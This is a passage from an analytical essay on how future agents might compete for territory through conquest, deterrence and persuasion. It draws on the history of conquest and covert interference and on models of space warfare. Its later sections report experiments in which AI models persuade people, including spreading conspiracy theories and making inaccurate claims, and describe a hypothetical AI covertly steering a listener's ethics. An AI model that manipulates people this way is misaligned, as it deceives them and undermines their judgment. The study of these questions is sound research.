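Even so, differences that formed on the frontier seem to have lasted more than a century after it closed. This suggests that closure doesn't quickly remove the traits an open frontier encouraged. The persistence of these differences is weaker evidence about competition between owners, because all these counties belonged to one country whose government kept them from taking each other's land. The study also doesn't measure whether individualistic counties gained or lost wealth or influence relative to others.

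### Conquest after the map filled

States had no such government above them. By 1914 they had claimed nearly all the world's habitable land, and European empires had divided most of Africa. Two world wars followed, so running out of unclaimed land was not enough to make states give up force for quieter methods. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, finds that forcible border changes between independent states declined only after 1945, and that the decline is clearest relative to the number of pairs of neighboring states.

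In early modern Europe, too, states that grew through war were more likely to grow again, according to research by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues on the years 1490 to 1790, which Schultz cites. The land they took gave them the power to take more. This kind of selection favors force once no unclaimed land is left.

The political scientist Dan Altman counted 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, about 1.6 a year, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an introduction to his book *Taking Territory*. An attempt counts if a state sends forces to seize territory and means to keep it. Large conquests have become rare since 1945, but small seizures have continued. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Now they more often take a small area first and hope the owner will let it go rather than fight. Altman calls this a fait accompli,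 and finds that many wars since 1945 began when an attacker misjudged how the owner would respond.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a much larger attempt at conquest. According to *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022), no state had tried to take over all of another internationally recognized state since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

### Changing the government and leaving the border

A state can also gain influence over territory by changing who governs it. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used government archives to list every American attempt to replace a foreign government during the Cold War, and found 64 covert attempts and 6 open ones. An attempt counts as covert if the United States tried to hide its role, for example by sponsoring a coup, planning an assassination or secretly helping rebels.

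Levin (2016), in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, found that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia intervened in about one in nine competitive elections for national leaders between 1946 and 2000, deliberately trying to help or hurt one side. The United States carried out 81 of these 117 interventions, and the Soviet Union or Russia carried out 36. Some were public, such as a promise of aid if the intervening country's preferred candidate won, while others were unknown to voters before the election.

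| What the count covers | Who did it | Period | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing territory by force (Altman) | Any state | 1918–2024 | 175 |
| Openly replacing a foreign government (O'Rourke) | United States | Cold War | 6 |
| Secretly replacing a foreign government (O'Rourke) | United States | Cold War | 64 |
| Openly or secretly influencing an election (Levin) | United States and Soviet Union or Russia | 1946–2000 | 117 |

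Two countries therefore interfered in elections about twice a year, more often than all the world's states together attempted conquest. But the counts measure very different things, since secretly paying for a party's posters costs far less than an invasion and gives much less control even if it works. The categories also overlap a little, because O'Rourke includes some secret election campaigns, though Levin leaves out coups.

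More than 60 percent of the covert operations failed, and most did not stay secret, according to O'Rourke's findings as reported in War on the Rocks (2019). Results varied by method. In a 2016 Washington Post article based on an earlier list of 66 operations, O'Rourke wrote that the side the United States backed won 12 of 16 election campaigns and that 9 of 14 coup attempts succeeded. Only 5 of 36 attempts to bring rebels or other armed groups to power succeeded. Even a success could be brief, because a ruler who owes power to a foreign state still has their own aims.

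These figures can't show which method works best, because governments chose methods to suit the case. They might have backed a political party where it already had a good chance, and armed rebels only where they had no other option. The same problem affects Levin's finding that public interventions help the favored side more than secret ones do. A foreign power may keep its help secret because voters would resent it. If the finding holds, it suggests that persuasion works better than infiltration. Public interventions count as persuasion here because voters know about the promise or threat.

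### Other reasons for the change

The end of free land explains the timing of conquest's decline poorly, since conquest continued for decades after 1914. Nuclear weapons, which appeared in 1945, fit the timing better. They made war between great powers far more dangerous, which would discourage large conquests while leaving room for small seizures and secret operations. But they can't be the whole explanation. Schultz notes that Latin American states had settled most of their border disputes by the 1930s, and that none of the settled borders came back into dispute during the Second World War.

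Economic change also made land less valuable to conquerors. Factories and service industries can create wealth in a small area, and trade gives a country access to resources in places it doesn't rule. Schultz cites evidence that states make fewer territorial claims when they are richer or depend less on natural resources. In terms of Wei Dai's model, the prize shrank, so states had less reason to spend resources fighting for it. Territory might not lose value in this way for agents in space that turned matter and energy directly into whatever they valued, because more territory would always give them more of what they wanted.

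Many scholars instead emphasize a norm against conquest, which the United Nations Charter wrote into law in 1945. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that European international law already set meaningful limits on conquest in the nineteenth century. The norm may itself have arisen partly because free land ran out. Fazal points out that President Woodrow Wilson found it easier to defend other countries' borders because the United States had already finished its own conquests. Owners satisfied with their share have good reason to support a rule that lets everyone keep what they hold.

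Borders also seem to become safer with age, as police, courts, tax offices and traders on both sides come to rely on knowing where the line is. Schultz finds that new territorial disputes are very rare between neighbors that have gone two decades without one. Schultz estimates that 80 percent of neighboring pairs in 2025 had either never had a dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Only 7 percent, or 24 pairs, had an active dispute that had involved military threats or force within those twenty years. This somewhat supports the hypothesis that owners mostly keep what they hold, though eighty years is a short time over which to test it.

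The other half of the proposed shift, toward secret influence, is harder to establish. The United States did change its methods. According to War on the Rocks, it openly sent troops into Mexico and the Dominican Republic in the early twentieth century, then turned to covert operations after it created the CIA in 1947. But interference itself is much older. Levin's dissertation, *`George Washington Must Go'*, takes its title from foreign interference in the American election of 1796, and a review published by LSE notes that Levin traces the practice back to a papal election in the sixteenth century. Nobody has counted such cases before 1945 as systematically as those since, so no one can tell whether they became more common as conquest declined.

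Even the modern counts keep changing. Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended the election data to 2014 and raised the number of cases by 37.4 percent, to about 161. Levin also searched the earlier decades again for interventions that the first count had missed, so the total could have risen without any increase in interference. If all the new cases had happened after 2000, they would amount to about three a year, compared with two a year before. The true failure rate could also be lower than 60 percent, because the list of successes omits any case in which a government installed a friendly ruler abroad and nobody found out.

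## Taking settled territory by force, and defending it

States kept conquering one another for decades after they had claimed nearly all the world's habitable land. Whether advanced agents would do the same depends partly on how hard it is to take territory compared with holding it, which military analysts call the offense-defense balance. As Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* explains, this balance varies with place and technology. Mountains favor defenders while open ground favors attackers, and the machine gun may have given defenders the advantage in the trenches of the First World War.

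### The price of deterrence

Economists often model conflict with a contest function, which converts each side's spending into a share of a prize. Gordon Tullock made the standard form popular in work on competition for political favors, and Jack Hirshleifer applied such functions to war. If the attacker spends a, the defender spends b, and d is the defense advantage, then

attacker's share = a / (a + d × b)

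Wei Dai's model of two players racing for a galaxy used the same formula with d equal to 1. An attacker that spends as much as the defender wins a tenth of the territory when d is 9 and a hundredth when d is 99.

Suppose the territory is worth V to both sides, and the defender spends first, where the attacker can see it. The attacker's profit is

V × a / (a + d × b) − a

The first small unit of attack gains V/(d × b) units of territory, and each further unit gains less. If the first unit doesn't pay for itself, no attack does. The defender can therefore make every attack unprofitable by spending

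b = V/d

A defender might do better by spending less and losing some land. If b is below V/d, the attacker's best reply leaves the defender with a share of √(d × b/V). After paying for its defenses, the defender has

√(V × d × b) − b

This is largest when b is d × V/4. If d is below 2, that amount is smaller than V/d, so the defender's best choice is to accept a partial loss. Once d reaches 2, full deterrence is best, and the defender has no reason to spend more than V/d, which is already enough to keep everything.

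| Defense advantage (d) | Defender spends (% of V) | Attacker spends (% of V) | Land the defender keeps | What the defender has after costs (% of V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 19 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| 9 | 11 | 0 | 100% | 89 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 99 |

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured d for a war in space. But they show that keeping the peace can use up much of a territory's value. When d is 2, defense uses up half of that value even though nobody attacks.

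The defenses an owner needs to deter an attack depend on the value of the territory, not on the attacker's wealth. Defenses that deter a poor neighbor can also deter a rich one, provided that each would attack only if it expected to profit.

Deterrence also requires the attacker to see the defenses. If the two sides choose their spending at the same time and d is 9, each spends 9 percent of V and the attacker takes a tenth of the land. The defender ends up with 81 percent of V, instead of the 89 percent it would keep if it deterred the attack.

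The defense needed to deter raids also depends on the formula's exact shape. More general versions raise each side's spending to a power. If the power is below 1, a small enough raid always gains more than it uses up, so no defense can stop raids completely. If the power is 2, the defender must spend V/(2√d) to deter raids. When d is 99, that is 5 percent of V, compared with 1 percent when the power is 1.

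### A war between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge analyzed how a war between neighboring galaxies might go and concluded that a well-prepared defender would have a large advantage. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. In the scenario, each galaxy belongs to one civilization that has reached technological maturity and uses the energy of all the galaxy's stars. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, like the Milky Way and Andromeda, and known physics limits both civilizations.

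An attacker could combine the light of many stars into a laser beam of about 10³⁵ watts. Pulling the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in a millisecond. Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is too short. The beam travels at the speed of light, so the victim gets no warning.

However, the attacker has to aim using old information, because light from the target takes 2.5 million years to arrive and the beam takes just as long to get back. Stars and planets follow predictable paths over that time, but a habitat with engines can change course. If a habitat drifting between the stars changes its speed by 100 meters per second, it ends up about 1.7 light-years from where the attacker expected it. A beam wide enough to cover that region would be about a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth. A change of 1 meter per second wouldn't protect the habitat, because the beam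 could cover the smaller region at nearly a thousand times the strength of sunlight.

Solid projectiles can correct their aim as they approach. At a large fraction of light speed they need no explosives, because the collision itself destroys the target. But the light from their launch arrives first, which gives a defender that sees it time to prepare. Over a distance of 2.5 million light-years, the defender would have about 280,000 years if the projectiles traveled at 90 percent of light speed, and about 25,000 years at 99 percent.

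The defender can deflect a projectile without destroying it. Lasers can blind its sensors and boil material off one side, which pushes it off course into empty space. Deflecting a projectile takes far less energy than launching it, which Wiblin calls the heart of the defender's advantage against these weapons.

An invasion fleet must carry fuel to slow down when it arrives, and its exhaust points toward the defenders for thousands of years. If it survives, it faces a whole galaxy's industry while its own supplies are millions of light-years away. Wiblin thinks a fleet could be useful only late in a war, after other weapons had badly weakened the defender.

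The best preparation for an attack is to spread out. A cautious civilization would remove hydrogen from its stars and distribute it among billions of mobile habitats, giving each enough fuel to run for billions of years. It would place sensors far outside the galaxy and scatter dust along likely routes of attack, to damage projectiles and make them easier to see. It would also hide weapons for a counterattack and watch for hostile self-copying probes inside its borders.

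### How well the physics holds up

An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections to Millidge's reasoning but agrees that defense probably dominates. The most serious concerns diffraction, the spreading of light as it travels. A mirror of width D focuses light of wavelength λ, at distance L, onto a spot with a radius of about

r = 1.22 × λ × L / D

Millidge's lasers use mirrors around 1,000 kilometers wide. With infrared light of one micrometer, the beam would make a spot about 29 million kilometers in radius at the other galaxy, instead of a few hundred kilometers. According to the critique, hitting a target that small would take a mirror at least 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But by the critique's own formula, a mirror about twice as wide as that distance could produce a spot 100 kilometers in radius.

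Even the smaller mirrors could destroy a planet. If beams with a total power of 10³⁵ watts covered the same 29-million-kilometer spot, the Earth would absorb enough energy in about six hours to pull it apart. Diffraction makes lasers much less precise, but it does little to protect targets that can't move.

The critique also argues that lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because signals between them take tens of thousands of years. They therefore could not respond to a moving target. However, an attack on a star could follow a schedule the attacker sent out long before.

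Millidge's suggestion of hiding behind a black hole is weaker because, according to the critique, a black hole's gravity bends passing light inward and concentrates some of it on the far side, where the shelter would be.

Another objection is that deflecting a projectile takes more than a small push. The critique estimates that pushing aside a million-ton projectile in about an hour would require 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating that projectile to 90 percent of light speed takes about a million times as much energy. This leaves the defender a lot of room for inefficiency, though it doesn't mean d is a million, because the defender needs lasers near everything the attacker might aim at, and some will fire at decoys.

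Spreading out won't hide a civilization either, because its habitats give off as much waste heat as they would close together. But the attacker would see that heat 2.5 million years late, so it would know that the habitats exist without knowing where they are now.

According to the critique, the whole argument is circular because it assumes that the two sides are equally strong. In the contest function, greater wealth alone doesn't make an attack profitable, but better technology could, by lowering d. The argument therefore depends more on Millidge's assumption of technological maturity than on the assumption of equal size.

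A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised a different problem, which is that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge attacks. An owner that gives up those structures is sacrificing output for defense even if it builds no weapons. If spreading out reduces an owner's output by 10 percent and its sensors and lasers use another 1 percent, it loses as much as it would to deter attackers with a d of 9.

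### Closer neighbors

Wiblin notes that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it must be smaller between neighbors in the same galaxy. Suppose two owners are 10 light-years apart. The attacker aims using light that left the target 10 years earlier, and its laser takes another 10 years to arrive. In those 20 years, a habitat that changes its speed by 100 meters per second ends up only about 63 million kilometers from its expected position, less than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A laser using all the light of one Sun-like star could cover the whole area where the habitat might be at about 22 times the strength of sunlight on Earth. Habitats would need to change speed by much more to be safe, and the defender would have only about 13 months' warning of a projectile traveling at 90 percent of light speed.

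Even distances within the Solar System offer some protection. In 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilisations age* (2023), Sandberg points out that a missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, giving them time to move. Spreading out already helps satellites in Earth orbit, where Inkstick argues that networks of thousands of small satellites are shifting the balance toward defense.

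But settlers in the Solar System may be unable to move or spread out for a long time. Nautilus' *What military theory tells us about future space warfare* notes that one large hole in a colony's dome could kill thousands of people. Earth is vulnerable too, because its gravity would speed up any rock dropped on it. Nautilus concludes that every side would lose more from war than it gained. A peace that rests on this is less secure than one based on strong defenses, because each side depends on its rivals' restraint.

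*Colder Wars* argues instead that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that preemptive strikes are almost guaranteed. An owner gains by striking first only if the strike disarms its rival. A surprise attack might disarm a rival that lives on a few planets or around one star, but if the rival has billions of moving habitats and hidden weapons, enough will probably survive to strike back.

### Owners that are not ready

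A large defense advantage doesn't protect an owner that spends too little on defense. When d is 9, an owner that spends 1 percent of V on defense instead of 11 percent loses 70 percent of its land to an attacker that spends 21 percent. An owner that spends nothing can lose everything to a very small force.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a newly landed replicator has a star system to itself but needs decades to build its first large power supply. A rival that arrives within those decades could take the system using few resources, but one that arrives a million years later would probably find the whole galaxy fortified.

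Humanity is not ready to defend itself either. Wiblin points out that an advanced civilization in a nearby galaxy could destroy the Earth, whose orbit is predictable far into the future. Life here has been visible for about a billion years and nobody has destroyed the Earth, which is some evidence that no hostile civilization is nearby. Wiblin thinks humans could place backups of their civilization in random orbits within 1,000 years.

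Owners might also misjudge d. Suppose an owner is 80 percent sure that d is 99 and thinks it is otherwise 9. If it spends only 1 percent of V, it can expect to end up with about 85 percent of V, because it does very badly when d is 9. If it spends 11 percent, it keeps 89 percent in either case. Even an owner that is fairly confident in its defenses should therefore spend much more than it would need to if its best guess were right.

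This also affects how to read one commenter's estimate, in reply to Carlsmith, that there is about an 80 percent chance of defense dominance in space. The commenter reasoned that distant targets are hard to reach in time, so whoever gets to resources first can protect them using a small fraction of their value. On that basis, the commenter estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. This calculation assumes that defense either takes few resources or doesn't work, but the share of resources it requires could be anywhere in between. Another participant asked for the reasoning behind the 80 percent, and a short argument from distance gives little support for so precise a figure, so Carlsmith's doubts seem justified.

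### Attackers that fight at a loss

Deterrence works by making attack unprofitable, but an attacker may have motives other than profit. Wiblin's example is an attacker whose ideology values the other civilization's destruction for its own sake. If ruining the territory is worth W to the attacker, the defender must spend W/d to deter it. When W is five times V and d is 99, the defender must spend 5 percent of V. When d is 9, full deterrence would take 56 percent of V, and the defender does better to spend 45 percent and lose a tenth of its land.

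A locust might not count the cost at all. Suppose a locust and another owner each hold territory worth V, and the locust burns everything it has in an attack. If the other owner knows this is coming and chooses its best defense, the result is:

| Defense advantage (d) | Defender spends (% of V) | Locust captures (% of V) | Defender has left (% of V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 | 33 | 44 |
| 99 | 9 | 10 | 81 |

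The locust does a lot of damage but ruins itself. When d is 99, it gives up its whole territory for a tenth of its neighbor's, and its share of their combined holdings falls from 50 percent to 11 percent.

Owners that stay out of the war gain most. Suppose ten owners start with equal territories, d is 9, and one of them, the locust, attacks another. The combined share of the remaining eight rises from 80 percent to 91 percent. They may still intervene because they could be attacked next, and Wiblin expects a war of this size to be visible across the universe.

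### Weapons that capture nothing

Some possible weapons would destroy territory and leave the attacker nothing to use. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists vacuum decay, self-replicating machines and strange matter, which is hypothetical and might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. JordanStone argues that one of these would almost inevitably destroy a galactic civilization unless an extremely effective government prevented it, because so many independent actors could set one off.

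Small risks add up across many owners. If a galaxy has a million owners, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering such a disaster in any million-year period, the chance that at least one does so in that time is 63 percent. Dispersed habitats are a poor defense against vacuum decay, which could spread at nearly the speed of light and leave nothing behind to recover. Over very long times, only the expansion of the universe would protect other groups of galaxies, by carrying them beyond the reach of the decay.

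Nobody knows whether agents could cause vacuum decay. The commenter who gave defense dominance an 80 percent chance estimated, based on the opinions of well-informed people, that there is about a 40 percent chance that agents could cause it. Someone replying to JordanStone argued that once a civilization has surrounded even one star with solar collectors, nothing could wipe it out unless current physics is badly wrong. On that view, space travel carries a small risk of disaster but probably doesn't doom the future.

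Another commenter saw a contradiction in expecting both vacuum decay and defense dominance. The first commenter replied that defense dominance means only that owners can easily keep others from taking their resources, and vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. This definition is reasonable for predicting who will own what, but even strong protection against capture doesn't ensure an owner's survival if a neighbor with few resources can destroy everything.

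An agent could even benefit from destroying its own territory. If it wants to use resources quickly and its neighbors want to save theirs, it could start a slow collapse from the inside. The outer part would then last long enough for the agent to use, but not long enough to be worth much to an invading neighbor.

### Threats and arms races

A rival can gain from a threat even when carrying it out would leave the rival worse off. Suppose a rival could destroy a tenth of an owner's territory but would lose 12 percent of V in doing so. If it demands 5 percent of V to leave the owner alone, the owner loses less by agreeing than by being attacked, and the rival gains 5 percent of V without attacking. If ten rivals make the same demand and the owner agrees each time, it loses half of what it has.

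If the rivals know that the owner never gives in to threats, they gain nothing by threatening it, and each would lose 12 percent by carrying out the threat. The outcome depends largely on whether the rivals can commit to attacking before the owner can commit to refusing. An agent has an advantage if it can prove how it will behave, or if it places little value on what the threatened attack would destroy.

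The owner's threat to retaliate can replace some of its defenses. When d is 9 and the owner spends 4 percent of V on defense, the attacker's best plan earns 16 percent of V. If the attacker expects to lose at least that much in a counterattack, it will stay away. This saves the owner money if its retaliatory weapons cost less than the additional 7 percent of V it would have to spend to deter the attack with defenses alone. But the threat works only if enough of those weapons survive the attack, the owner knows who attacked, and the attacker believes that the owner will respond.

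Weapons built for retaliation also worry the neighbors. A laser's purpose is especially hard to judge, because its owner could use it to send power between settlements, deflect projectiles or burn another galaxy's planets. Each side may then build more because the other did, although both would prefer smaller arsenals. As in the race for galaxies, they might agree to avoid the waste, but Carlsmith points out that a locust would refuse, because it likes building weapons. If space warfare didn't favor defense, the locust's neighbors would have to keep matching its arsenal.

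If d is large, such a race would have a stopping point, because spending more than V/d gives an owner no further protection against an attacker that attacks only when it expects to gain more than it spends. Two owners that each hold territory worth V would together spend 1 percent of what they own if d is 99, and 11 percent if d is 9.

### Which owners force would favor

If every owner spends enough to deter the others, no territory changes hands by force. Wiblin expects this outcome, and expects a few million years of settlement to largely determine who owns what from then on. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by keeping to its own territory than by invading its neighbors.

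Owners that failed to prepare would still lose their territory to force, but owners would not gain by spending ever more on defense. When d is 9, an owner that spends twice the deterrent amount keeps no more land than one that spends just enough, and has 78 percent of V left instead of 89 percent, so over time it would have less to invest or trade. The most successful owners would spend close to the deterrent amount, with some margin for uncertainty.

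Agents with very different values can build the same sensors and lasers, so the need to defend territory selects for values only if some values increase the resources that defense requires. An owner that cares about living planets can't scatter them on random orbits, and one whose minds have to think quickly may need to keep its computers close together, where a laser can hit them. An owner that refuses on principle to retaliate could still move its habitats and deflect projectiles, but it would have to devote more resources to these defenses than an owner willing to strike back.

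If d is well below 2, owners unwilling to attack their neighbors would steadily lose land to those that were willing. In the example where d is 0.5, the attacker spends 19 percent of V and takes 75 percent of the land, which gives it more to spend on its next attack. Each conquest would then make the next one easier, as it did in early modern Europe.

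## Gaining territory by persuading its owners

Persuasion can work even when defenders have a large advantage, because an owner that adopts another agent's values will willingly use its territory to promote them. Nothing is damaged, and the owner maintains the defenses that made an invasion hopeless.

Messages are also free of some of the limits on weapons. A laser beam too spread out to harm a moving habitat could still carry a message to it. One broadcast at the speed of light could reach every owner in a galaxy, and the sender would need no fleet, and no fuel to slow one down. Human governments already try something similar when they openly back a candidate in another country's election.

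### How fast a value could spread

Suppose every owner holds value A or value B, and x is A's share of the territory. Owners convert each other by talking. If everyone is equally likely to talk to everyone else, conversations between the two sides are proportional to x(1 − x). Let a be the rate at which A's owners win over B's, and b the rate at which B's win over A's. Then

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x), where s = a − b

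This is the replicator equation for two types whose growth rates differ by s. A takes 2 ln(99)/s to go from 1 percent to 99 percent. If s is 0.1 percent per century, that is about 920,000 years. A would reach 2.7 percent after 100,000 years and half after 460,000. If s were ten times lower, the same change would take 9.2 million years, still very short compared with the trillions of years that owners in the same group of galaxies can spend talking.

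Selection here favors both persuading others and resisting persuasion. Suppose a, the rate at which A wins over B's owners, is 0.3 percent per century, and b, the rate at which B wins over A's, is 0.2 percent, so A gains ground. If B's owners become half as willing to listen, a falls to 0.15 percent and the net rate s (a − b) becomes −0.05 percent. A then shrinks, even though its arguments are as good as before and B's are no better.

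If owners on both sides stop listening, the shares freeze. Here is what happens to a value that starts at 1 percent with an s of 0.1 percent per century:

| What owners do | A's final share |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps listening | Almost 100% |
| Everyone stops after 460,000 years | 50% |
| Everyone stops after 100,000 years | 2.7% |
| Willingness to listen halves every 100,000 years | 4.1% |
| 60 percent of owners hold B and never listen | At most 40% |

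### Small groups that never change their minds

In the conversion model, a value with any net advantage spreads, however few owners hold it. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) describes a model in which small groups usually fail to win over everyone else. Each agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker states one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents keep only that one. If not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a committed group, which holds A and never changes.

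An agent that holds B and hears A once ends up with both opinions. While almost everyone else is still saying B, it will probably hear B next and drop A again. The committed group can overcome this only if it makes up more than about 9.8 percent of the population. Doubling the population adds only a fixed amount to the time A takes to spread to everyone if the group is above that threshold, but roughly squares the time if the group is below it. A committed 1 percent of a million owners would in practice never win, though a group below the threshold might win among a few dozen owners through a lucky run of conversations.

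The threshold depends on strong assumptions. Ordinary agents give up an opinion very easily, and Xie and colleagues note that their model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their minds. An owner deciding what to do with a galaxy has far more at stake. The model also has committed agents on only one side. If even a few of B's supporters were equally committed, A could never convert everyone.

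Other models produce different results. In *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012), agents tend to follow their neighbors. A committed minority has almost no influence while the consensus is strong, but it can swing the whole network when the consensus weakens. The review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) notes that real shifts of opinion are often fast once they begin, as with attitudes toward unmarried couples living together.

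### AI systems persuading people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions 9.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

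The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims and 16 percent on average. The errors seem to have been a side effect, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

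Conversations with a model were also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. This advantage would be hard to use across space, because an owner 10 light-years away would wait 20 years for each reply. A persuader could instead send a program that holds the conversation on arrival, but the owner would have to run a stranger's code and risk infiltration.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't reliably help. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing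 speeds. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

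Fading makes a large difference in the conversion model. If A's owners drift back to B at a rate δ, without anyone persuading them, then

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) − δ·x

and A's share settles at 1 − δ/s. When s is 0.1 percent per century and δ is 0.05 percent, A stops at half the territory. If δ is larger than s, A dies out. A value that wins converts quickly can therefore lose to one that keeps them.

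### Models persuading models

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulated discussions, each among 18 to 42 agents running on the same language model. The agents posted and read messages for ten rounds, in networks copied from Twitter. When a single agent tried to persuade the others, the average opinion generally moved toward its position. When two equally capable agents argued for opposite sides, opinions ended up much closer to the view the model gave when asked without any discussion.

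An agent's resistance to persuasion depends partly on its design. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), agents changed their beliefs more or less often depending on how open-minded the researchers had told them to be. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that agents were 21 percentage points more persuasive on average when they shared their reasoning. On questions with a right answer, reasoning also made agents up to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong one.

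These experiments don't come close to testing mature agents. The human participants were paid volunteers who talked about policies for a few minutes, and little or nothing depended on what they decided. Researchers assigned the models in the simulated discussions their starting opinions, and the models had no territory to lose. A mature owner could spend a thousand years on a reply, check every claim and consult a copy of itself that had not heard the arguments.

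The owner's persuaders would also be more capable. A persuader that obtained a copy of the owner could privately try millions of messages on it and then send the one that worked, which nobody can do to a person. The experiments therefore don't show whether persuasion or resistance would improve faster.

### When every side advertises

Firms in a saturated market face a problem similar to that of owners in a full galaxy. Nearly everyone who wants the product already buys it, so advertising mainly moves customers from one firm to another. For example, the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, and the industry's advertising spending fell by about 30 percent that year. Yet cigarette sales per adult were about 4 percent higher in 1973 than in 1970. The comparison is imperfect, because the ban also ended most of the free anti-smoking messages that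 broadcasters had been required to carry. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the advertising had been competition for existing smokers.

Owners might spend heavily on persuading each other and end up with the shares they would have had if nobody had spent anything, as in Wei Dai's model of two players competing for a galaxy. An owner that stopped would lose territory, so the spending could continue indefinitely.

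The amount of persuasion may also matter more than its quality. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomized experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience, and note that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. If the same is true of mature agents, persuasion would favor owners that have the resources to broadcast constantly, whatever they believe.

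Converting an owner to a new value could be worth far more than winning a customer through advertising. A smoker who changes brands can change back next week, but an owner might use its technology to make its new value permanent.

### Whether true views have an edge

Persuasion would gradually spread accurate beliefs if true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, but two experiments suggest they are not. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference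 was small enough to be due to chance. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes another experiment, in which an AI was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers.

Costello and colleagues did find some advantages for the truth. Arguments against the theories moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, while arguments in favor moved 7 percent that far. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Telling the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect to 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, but the effect stayed at 11 points when it argued against one. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories.

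Most of these advantages depend on people hearing a correction or on someone building an honest persuader. Honesty gives limited protection, because a persuader can mislead people by selecting true facts. Even when GPT-4o was free to lie, most of its claims for the conspiracy theories were accurate.

Competition between owners would correct some false beliefs, because an owner that is wrong about how engines work will lose ships. But an owner with mistaken values, if values can be mistaken, may still build excellent ships and hold its territory forever. We can therefore infer little about whether good values have an advantage from evidence that truth has one on factual questions.

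### Persuasion about values

Wei Dai is especially worried about arguments that nobody knows how to check. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy (how philosophical reasoning works and when to trust it), which could take decades. In an online exchange with Christiano, Dai imagined an AI that seems to be having an ordinary conversation about ethics while steering the listener toward a chosen conclusion.

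Christiano replied that recognizing manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If an owner's AI advisers know everything the persuader knows, the persuader can't predictably shift their judgment in its favor, because they will correct for its attempts. For example, a naive listener who hears five good arguments for a conclusion counts five for it and none against, but a listener who knows that the persuader could have found five equally good arguments for the opposite conclusion learns nothing from the count.

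This defense is weaker if the listener doesn't know what the persuader left out. Christiano accepted that it could fail when the right answer depends on information that other people have but the listener and its AI lack. The defense also assumes that the advisers can judge the arguments, which Dai doubts. A developer can train an AI to be persuasive by measuring whether people change their minds, but there is no comparable test of whether a philosophical argument is correct.

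Carlsmith suggests that some values may be easier to persuade others of, even without manipulation. Rivals can copy skill at persuasion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a method for choosing the most persuasive replies made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. But an owner can't copy the appeal of a rival's values without giving up its own values. If all sides became equally skilled, differences in appeal would matter more, just as the audience's inclinations mattered more when two AI persuaders argued against each other.

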